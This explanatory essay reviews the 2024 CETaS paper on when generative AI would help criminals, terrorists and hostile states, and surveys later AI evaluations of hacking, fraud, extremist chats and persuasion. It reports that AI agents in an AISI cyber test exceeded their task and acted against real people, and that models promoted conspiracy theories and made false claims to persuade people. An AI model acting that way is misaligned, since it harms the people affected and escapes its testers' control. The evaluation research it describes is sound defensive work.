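# The 2024 CETaS paper on when generative AI would help malicious actors, and how it has held up

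## What the 2024 paper forecast and how it reached its judgments

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, code, images, audio or video in response to a request. Since ChatGPT popularised it in late 2022, governments have tried to work out how much it helps malicious actors such as criminals, terrorists and hostile states. In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) asked what would have to change for that help to grow sharply. Their paper, published on 30 July 2024, covers three areas: malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning.

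The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published the paper. CETaS is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and exists to inform British security policy. Ardi Janjeva, the lead author, works there on AI and intelligence and, according to the online journal LLRX, came from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Sarah Mercer is a principal researcher at the Turing who studies how groups of AI systems behave together. The other two authors were Tvesha Sippy and Anna Gausen.

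The 2024 CETaS paper combined the views of government practitioners with a literature review. It described how far malicious actors had adopted generative AI, what commonly held them back, and what they might do with it next. Practitioners are a sensible place to start because officials see evidence that is never published in journals, such as foiled plots and seized devices, but outsiders cannot check what they saw. This account is based on the paper's published abstract and a summary from CREST, a UK security research centre.

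Readers sometimes credit the July 2024 paper with findings from two related CETaS documents. The first, *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), is a much broader study published in December 2023, which Janjeva, Mercer and Gausen all worked on. It contains the judgments on fraud and disinformation, subjects the July paper does not cover. The second, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024), came out in June 2024 and covers only malicious software. Mercer worked on all three documents, and Janjeva commented on drafts of the June paper, so where the three agree, they should count as one body of opinion rather than three separate confirmations.

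### The conditions for a sharp rise in risk

CETaS uses "inflection point" to mean a change after which risk rises much faster than before. CREST mentions technological breakthroughs, changes in regulation and new applications as possible causes. Risk can jump instead of climbing steadily when a harmful tool works only once it is complete. Suppose a harmful program needs ten working parts and a novice can write none of them. If a model can write only nine, the program won't run, so nearly all of the added risk comes when a model can also write the tenth, even if that part is no harder than the others.

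Malicious code, or malware, is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer system. The conditions for malicious code are that AI systems write sophisticated malware autonomously, cooperate in malicious teams, or use advanced programming tools. Each is a step from a chatbot towards an AI agent, a system that uses tools to plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. Someone still has to test the code a chatbot suggests, whereas an agent with programming tools can run the code, read the error message and try again. Several agents can also divide the work, much as a criminal group does.

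For radicalisation, the list includes greater social awareness and persuasiveness, which would make AI systems more useful for extremist messaging. It also includes better retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. A system that draws on a movement's own texts could tailor its appeals to one listener. The same improvements would also help charities raise money. CREST notes that many inflection points bring legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, so an assessment has to weigh both.

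The paper's conditions for weapons and attack planning are adaptation to context, links with narrow AI tools, and automated targeting. A narrow tool does one specialised job, such as predicting how a molecule will behave. A language model cannot do that job well alone, but it could operate the tool for a user who lacks the training.

Slower changes in society, which the CREST summary calls systemic factors, underlie all three areas. Generations that grow up depending on generative AI may use it differently and gradually lose technical competence. Decentralised training, in which many scattered computers build a model together, could put AI development beyond central oversight. The third factor is human over-reliance on AI, which Mercer and Watson illustrate with software. New programmers who rely on a coding assistant may never learn to catch serious bugs, and the extra bugs would give attackers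 more openings even if the attackers' own skills did not improve. Mercer and Watson cite an industry analysis which projected that the share of code rewritten within two weeks of being written would be twice as high in 2024 as in 2021.

### Readiness to adopt

Earlier studies had concentrated on technological change. Janjeva and colleagues argued that an assessment should cover the preferences and internal dynamics of malicious groups as well as the models, because a capability does harm only when someone who wants to do harm adopts it. That person has to find the tool, trust it, know how to use it, and belong to a group that tolerates its use.

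The December 2023 report has the best examples of how a test of a model's writing would not measure what decides whether anyone uses it. A participant in a closed CETaS workshop on terrorism thought that jihadist groups would not readily delegate messages to a chatbot because authenticity matters to them, whereas the extreme right might care less about who owns the words. A government interviewee said that a state planning a disinformation campaign does not need generative AI, because the difficulty is in the infrastructure that gets material in front of the right people.

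Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) later made much the same point about hacking in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argued that assessing risk requires not only measuring what a language model can do but also analyzing how attackers adopt tools and how much damage could follow.

The readiness argument has a weakness: much of it would stop applying under one of the paper's own conditions for higher risk, the autonomous writing of malware. Readiness matters most while a tool needs a skilled user. If an agent plans the work and checks the result, the user's competence matters far less, and readiness becomes a matter of willingness and access. Willingness would still limit use, because a group that distrusts chatbots for religious or security reasons does not lose that distrust just because chatbots improve. Terrorists' slow uptake of AI since the paper was published suggests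 that such reluctance can last.

The practical recommendation was sociotechnical evaluation, which means judging an AI system by its capabilities, how people use it and the social conditions around it. CREST takes these three layers from a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. For a chatbot that can write extremist propaganda, an evaluator at the capability layer tests whether the model produces the text on request. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator shows people the text and measures whether it influences them. At the systemic layer, the evaluator studies what happens once such text is widespread, such as whether platforms remove it or readers stop paying attention to it.

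CREST reports that 85.6% of existing AI evaluations address capability, testing the model by itself, while 5.3% address human interaction and 9.1% address systemic effects. These figures cover AI evaluations in general, so the split for malicious use alone may differ, and a count of studies doesn't measure their quality. Even so, the imbalance is a problem for anyone who accepts the CETaS paper's argument, because the factors the paper treats as decisive belong to human interaction and systemic effects, the two layers with the least evidence. CREST proposes adding assessments that start from intelligence about how malicious actors operate.

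### Fraud, extremism, weapons and malware in the companion documents

The December 2023 report drew on interviews and focus groups held between June and September of that year. The participants came from government, academia, industry and civil society, and numbered 50 according to the method section or more than 50 according to the summary. The researchers chose people for their expertise and then asked them to suggest others. This is a common way to recruit from a small professional field, but it tends to gather people who already know and agree with one another.

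The CETaS paper concluded that generative AI mostly increases the speed and scale of existing dangers, and it stated this most confidently about fraud. Fraudsters had always had to trade quality against quantity, and most sent crude messages to very many people and accepted a low success rate. Generative AI writes polished messages in a style suited to a particular victim, and automation could send them in bulk. Interviewees disagreed about voice cloning. Some considered the technical problem solved, while one asked whom a cloned voice would convince, since a frightened relative on the telephone is easier to fool than a forensic examiner.

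Disinformation came up more often in the interviews than any other risk. Janjeva and colleagues concluded that generative AI could be a force multiplier for it, especially when text, images, audio and video support one another in the last hours before a vote. They also recorded doubts, because false content that AI makes cheaper to produce still needs distribution, and the teams that shut down influence campaigns usually look for suspicious behaviour among accounts, which better writing does not hide.

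The December report was more sceptical that AI would help with radicalisation. Radicalisation usually begins with a trusted contact and depends on qualities such as empathy and humour, and the report judged that the AI of the day was unlikely to replicate this human element soon. It expected AI to be more useto extremists for glorification, meaning propaganda for people who already sympathise. One case in the report counts against this judgment. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow intending to kill the Queen, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged the plan. Although a single case cannot establish that the chatbot changed the outcome, it shows that a person can come to treat a chatbot as the trusted contact, a role the report's reasoning had reserved for humans.

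The report's most careful reasoning was about weapons. It quoted an interviewee who said that the technology "democratises violence", and described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students without scientific training obtained, within an hour, chatbot answers relevant to causing a pandemic. It then gave two reasons for caution. The first was that a novice may not know what to ask and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The second was that getting from an answer to a lethal material requires a large technical leap, because the work is specialised and physical. A fraudulent email, by contrast, needs no skill beyond language and is finished once the model has written it. The report said that laboratories that let AI models operate equipment directly over the internet could make the leap smaller. The July paper's condition about links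 between generative AI and narrow tools reflects a similar concern.

In June 2024, Mercer and Watson asked whether generative AI could, by itself, create new malware that exploits zero-days (software flaws that attackers can use and the software's maker does not yet know about) and evades the best defences. They concluded that it could not. They held that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could not reason well enough to find and exploit new flaws or to balance stealth against function, and that the models had learned from mediocre examples. The best attack methods stay out of public training data because they are too valuable to share; a single one can sell for up to $7 million. Criminals had removed the safeguards from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, but this did not give them access to those methods.

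The strongest evidence against this view at the time was an experiment from April 2024, in which agents running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities in a test set after reading public descriptions of them. Mercer and Watson were not persuaded. The agents could search the web, and a later check found ready-made attack code online for 11 of the flaws, so the agents may have looked up the attacks. This objection was fair, but it did not establish that models lacked the ability, and they went further than their evidence when they wrote that current model architectures could not fully deliver reasoning. In 2026 the director of CETaS told the centre's annual showcase that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws autonomously, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*.

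Mercer and Watson's other piece of evidence was that detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This is a weaker indicator than it looks, because detections could stay flat while AI-assisted crime grew. They report that 75% of the intrusions detected in the previous year involved no malware, because criminals had found it easier to steal passwords and deceive employees, which is where they expected AI to help most.

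### Scoring a forecast without dates

Forecasters often score a prediction by subtracting 1 from the probability they gave if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squaring the result. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast that autonomous AI malware would appear by the end of 2026 would score 0.49 if it appeared and 0.09 if it did not. A list of conditions cannot be scored this way because it has no probability or deadline. Without a deadline, it can never be clearly wrong, since any unmet condition might still be met later.

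The list is a guide to what an analyst should watch. An analyst can also use it for a rougher kind of scoring, by checking whether each condition was met and whether harm then rose.

To judge whether AI can write sophisticated malware autonomously, an analyst needs a test in which an AI agent must find a flaw and write working code to exploit it, without human help or a web search that could supply the answer. The number of successful intrusions and the losses from them would measure harm better than the number of new malware samples. If the agent succeeds and harm then climbs faster than before, that would support the forecast, though the analyst would still have to rule out other causes. If harm climbs while agents keep failing the test, the inflection point was in the wrong place, and ordinary help from chatbots was enough to increase harm.

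The forecast is hard to assess if a condition is met but harm does not rise. Defenders may have used the same models to repair their software first, or the attackers may need more time. The CETaS paper allows a third explanation, that the actors were not ready. This may well be true, but it can be used to excuse any forecast of this kind unless the analyst says beforehand what adoption would look like and where it should show up.

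The conditions also differ in how specific they are. Autonomous malware is fairly definite, but "improved" persuasiveness and "enhanced" retrieval are matters of degree, and almost any new generation of models would satisfy them. For radicalisation, then, almost everything depends on the second question.

*The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, offers a more orderly procedure. It starts with one AI system and one malicious use, then considers plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility means whether the system can do the thing at all, even once. It is usually tested by red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to elicit the harmful behaviour. Performance means how well the system does it, at what cost, and with what advantage over other methods. It includes uplift, which is how much more a person can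 do with an AI system than with the tools they already had, such as web search. Evidence of observed use comes from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

Plausibility and performance together split the first scoring question in two. This helps because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts meets a condition in theory but not in practice. Observed use does not fully answer the second question, because criminals may use a tool constantly and do no more damage than they did without it. It can also be hard to detect, since malicious users try to hide it. A negative result at the plausibility stage may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. As a safety margin, they suggest that testers treat a misuse as plausible if a system comes close to the harmful task and further training or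 better tools could close the gap.

The framework can be applied only after someone has named a malicious use worth testing, and it recommends asking experts in different fields. The CETaS paper did this for its three areas. The framework also helps show how much a piece of evidence establishes. The MIT exercise, for example, belongs to the plausibility stage because it showed that chatbots gave untrained students relevant answers. It did not show how much more the students learned than they would have from a search engine, or whether any of them could have used the answers in a laboratory.

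## Tests of AI models on hacking, fraud and extremist conversation

Autonomous hacking is the easiest of the 2024 paper's conditions to test, because a tester can check whether an attack worked. The success of fraud or radicalisation depends on how a person responds, so a tester without human participants has to grade the model's words instead.

### The 87% experiment

The experiment that Mercer and Watson doubted in June 2024 was small. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws in real open-source software, most of them in web applications. These were one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. The researchers gave an agent the public description of each flaw, along with a browser, a command line and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5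 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

The 87% success rate includes every flaw the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, but an attacker can usually try again, so the higher figure is reasonable. The researchers estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80, against roughly $25 for a human expert. GPT-4's 7% success rate when the researchers withheld the descriptions matters more for the CETaS forecast. It identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases and exploited one. In the spring of 2024, GPT-4 could often use a flaw that someone else had described, but it could rarely find one and turn it into an attack.

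The security specialist Chris Rohlf found the ready-made attack code. His article *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that most of the 11 exploits were only a few lines long and that the official US vulnerability database linked to all of them. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of their 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent still exploited nine of those. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have remembered the answers, but it could have looked them up. Rohlf thought that a true test would supply the description and forbid searching. He tried this by hand on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. One attempt on one flaw is weak evidence too, and outsiders could not settle the question because Fang and colleagues had released neither their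 code nor the model's outputs.

### Hacking tests since 2024

In later experiments, the agents could not look up the answer. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had two agents try to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to develop their own by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. They solved most of Heelan's challenges in under an hour each.

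The longest public record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023. It grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and the best completed about 50% by 2025. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model, which the CETaS director later discussed, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026.

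AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

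These figures are imprecise because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the model's limit. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process per task, so the results understate what a patient attacker could get from it.

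For longer attacks AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break through step by step without human help.

| Range | The agent's task | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for an expert | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
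| Cooling Tower | Attack a network that includes industrial control systems | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Take over a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The Zero Energy result dates from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes routes through the network that its designers did not intentionally create, so Zero Energy tests discovery better than the earlier ranges did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

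The task was easier than a real attack because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access went beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by October.

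Anthropic tested Mythos Preview differently, by having it search real software for zero-days and build exploits for them, because it said no public exploit benchmark was hard enough. Harder benchmarks soon followed. *ExploitGym* tests whether models can write working attacks for 898 real vulnerabilities, and reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), though many of the vulnerabilities may not permit the kind of attack the test requires.

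The evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap is much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It judged the model perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but noted that earlier models were already very good at this. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

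Mythos Preview's successors have improved more gradually. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own cyber tests.

### What remains of the June 2024 limits

Mercer and Watson's claim that language models could not reason well enough to find and exploit new flaws is no longer true. Their argument about training data is also much weaker now, because an agent that can read source code and test its own ideas does not need to have been trained on the best attack methods, which may still be secret.

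The CETaS paper's doubt about stealth remains unresolved because AISI's ranges did not test it. In the Mythos Preview trials, a model was not penalised for actions that would have triggered alarms in a real company. An agent that succeeds in every run under those conditions might still fail quickly on a monitored network.

### CETaS on Mythos and defence

Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, opened the centre's 2026 showcase by arguing that companies could use models like Mythos Preview to find and patch their own weaknesses first, Computer Weekly reported. Adam Beaumont, the interim director of AISI and a former chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, was more cautious. Describing the 32-step attack, he said the model "was a system that hacked" and had not merely answered a question about hacking.

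Data from Epoch AI support Babuta's view. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. Some of that rise may reflect spending rather than a better model, since Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the work. Whether the companies found the flaws because of a better model or a bigger budget makes little difference to their security.

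But a fix doesn't protect a company until it is installed, and it can help an attacker work out what was wrong. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits from them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Finding more flaws therefore helps defenders only if they also install patches faster than they used to.

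Babuta's argument also depends on defenders getting the best models first. Anthropic had expected another company to need six to eighteen months to match Mythos Preview, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had comparable results within weeks. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.5 had matched only an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly ahead.

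Open-weight models matter more for criminals, because no company can monitor their use or withdraw them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was well short of Mythos Preview, and AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump in capability. If they do so at the same pace, defenders have only months before they match Mythos Preview.

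### Fraud

AISI's results on fraud were much less alarming. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Anna Gausen, who co-wrote the 2024 CETaS paper, had by then joined AISI.

The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims, and wrote two prompts for each stage. They varied the criminal's skill and whether the prompts stated a criminal purpose. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios for realism. The study produced 20,088 evaluations, which another AI model graded on two six-point scales. The scales measured whether the answer gave a criminal something usable and whether it offered more than a web search would.

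Of the responses, 88.5% scored one or two for usability, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. On the second scale, 67.5% were no better than basic search results. Only 5.6% contained material a criminal could use immediately. Harmless-sounding requests got more help than openly criminal ones, but still not much.

A model can score low because it is unable to help or because it refuses. Results for open-weight models with their safeguards removed help to separate the two. These models gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, about four times the overall rate, and detailed guidance beyond ordinary search results in 10.7%, compared with 7.5% overall. Removing the safeguards made models much more likely to write scam material but gave them little extra knowledge about how to run a scam.

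For the web-search baseline, experts judged what a search would return, and nobody compared people using a model with people using a search engine. The study also covered only text, which leaves out voice cloning. Its results do not conflict with the judgment in the December 2023 CETaS report that AI mainly helps fraudsters work faster and reach more people, because the grades measured how useful each answer was, and an experienced fraudster may want only to produce many competent messages quickly.

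### Extremist conversation

In work funded by AISI, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested how chatbots respond to someone who is drifting towards violence or hatred. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) covers ten systems: six general-purpose chatbots, three companion apps that simulate a friend or partner, and Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab.

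Each of ISD's conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny or anti-migrant hate and represented one of three phases of radicalisation. In "extremism priming", the user is curious or aggrieved but does not yet hold extremist views. In "reinforcement", the user already holds them, and in "behavioural escalation", the user wants to act on them. Two analysts each held a separate ten-prompt conversation with every system for every combination of topic and phase, producing 1,800 responses. They rated each response from one (no risk) to five (critical risk).

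Scores differed far more between systems than between topics. Claude averaged 1.1, Grok 1.3, ChatGPT and DeepSeek 1.4, Gemini 1.9, and the companions Replika and Nomi 2.2. Arya averaged 4.2, and 162 of its 180 responses were high-risk, compared with 54 of the 1,620 from all the other systems. Even Arya's responses opposed violence, and the most common harm in the high-risk responses was support for conspiracy theories.

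The CETaS paper's forecast linked the risk of radicalisation to AI systems becoming more socially aware and persuasive, but in ISD's tests the developer's intentions seem to have mattered more. Arya's answers followed a White Christian nationalist line, and an extremist group could build something similar without a technical breakthrough.

Dukić and colleagues expected the systems to push back more firmly as users moved closer to action, but found no such pattern. Excluding Arya, scores averaged 1.8 in priming, 1.6 in reinforcement and 1.7 in escalation. Scores rose within conversations, however, from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose most, by 1.5 points, and the chatbot sometimes adopted views it had rejected at the start. The analysts may have contributed to the rise in scores, because they were free to press harder when a system began to resist less.

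Companions produced 33 of the 54 high-risk responses that didn't come from Arya, although they were only three of the nine systems. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because ISD gave its companions personalities that were "edgy", judgement-free and unafraid to speak the truth, which is close to telling them not to object. Real users can choose such a personality too, so the result is still relevant, but it doesn't show that companion apps are riskier by default.

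### From test scores to harm

To illustrate their point about attackers' adoption of AI and its impact, Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them and were right between a third and just over half of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the answers sped up familiar techniques for people who already had some skill but did not let a novice carry out a whole attack.

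Computer vision offered a precedent. Over a decade, researchers had published thousands of papers on how tiny changes to an image can fool a vision system, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the technique to cause harm in a working system. Attackers had simpler options, such as wearing a mask.

The precedent fits the newest hacking tests less well, since criminals already want to take over company networks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criteria for adoption also point to a higher risk than they did in 2025. They asked whether a tool cuts costs, lets attackers reach more targets, requires little skill and helps them avoid detection. An agent that can take over a network for about $50 without human help does well on cost and scale, and would do well on skill if criminals could get it without safeguards. Evidence is still lacking on whether it would help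 them avoid detection.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged the main argument for testing before harm appears, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. Broad testing at least gives a warning. AISI makes a similar case when it describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and criminals being able to use it cheaply. Annual crime figures come out only after the year ends, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a government that waited for those figures could lose the whole buffer before it began to prepare.

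## Experiments with people on persuasion and dangerous skills

To find out whether anyone does more harm because an AI model exists, researchers have to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do or believe afterwards. Testing the model alone cannot show this, because the person using it may ask the wrong question, ignore a good answer, or be able to find the same information with a search engine.

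### Calculating uplift

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group gets ordinary tools such as web search, and the other group gets the same tools plus an AI model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so a later difference between them probably comes from the AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the model does the task alone, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the person added anything.

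The uplift ratio is performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 laboratory trial in which 68.8% of novices with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those with only the internet. The ratio is about 1.25, meaning the AI group was about a quarter more likely to succeed. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, which is just over the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

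The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that AI has given people an ability they did not have before. But in a small trial, the control group might have failed by chance.

### Political opinions

Persuasion experiments measure a change of opinion instead of a completed task. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), from AISI and several universities. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a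 control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

Conversations with the models were more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

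The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less likely to be true. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since a model told to invent evidence made more of them but did not persuade more people.

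On political opinions, these results meet the CETaS paper's condition of greater persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, while the version from August 2024, the month after the paper came out, moved them 8.6. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) adds that AI can now outdo human experts at changing views in short text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also brought a small open-weight model level with the August 2024 GPT-4o, raising its effect from about 6 points to about 9, by having a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. An extremist group could afford to run a model of that size itself.

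Not every comparison favours AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. A professional advertisement may be harder to beat than a block of text.

The other half of the condition, greater social awareness, has less support. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal stories, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The December 2023 CETaS report argued that radicalisation depends on trust, empathy and humour, but the models in this study persuaded people by supplying many facts. If persuasion depends mainly on facts, the CETaS paper's condition about retrieval may matter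 more than the one about social awareness.

Changing someone's opinion is also far short of radicalising them. A person can shift ten points on housing policy without changing how they live, whereas radicalisation means accepting a worldview that justifies hatred or violence, and sometimes acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested the step from opinion to action with 14,779 British adults. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The researchers compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a modest link between changing opinions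 and prompting action.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it prompted action mainly among people who did. An extremist recruiter might therefore gain more from a chatbot that pushes sympathisers to act than from one that tries to convert strangers. This fits the prediction in the December 2023 report that AI would mostly help with propaganda for people who already sympathise. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, and the researchers paid participants for their attention, which a recruiter would have to earn.

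### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist material than most policy questions are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. The experiments had no control group because earlier work had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

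With the safeguards removed from GPT-4o, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Average change in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 |
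| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. A single instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the effect without weakening the model's ability to argue against conspiracies. Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead with true facts by leaving out their context. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it. The developer's choices made a large difference, as they did in ISD's tests of chatbots with extremist users.

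The new beliefs were easy to undo. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people almost 6 points less convinced than they had been at the start. Outside an experiment, people may not get such a correction. The participants were also undecided, so the results may not apply to committed believers.

AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs even while news is breaking. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat. Evidence of a lasting effect was mixed. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation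 did not change support for political violence, which was already very low even among these participants. An experiment with ordinary volunteers can therefore reveal little about what influences the few people who do support violence.

### Attack plans on paper

The early evidence on weapons came from written plans. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, reported an exercise in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The exercise used models from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

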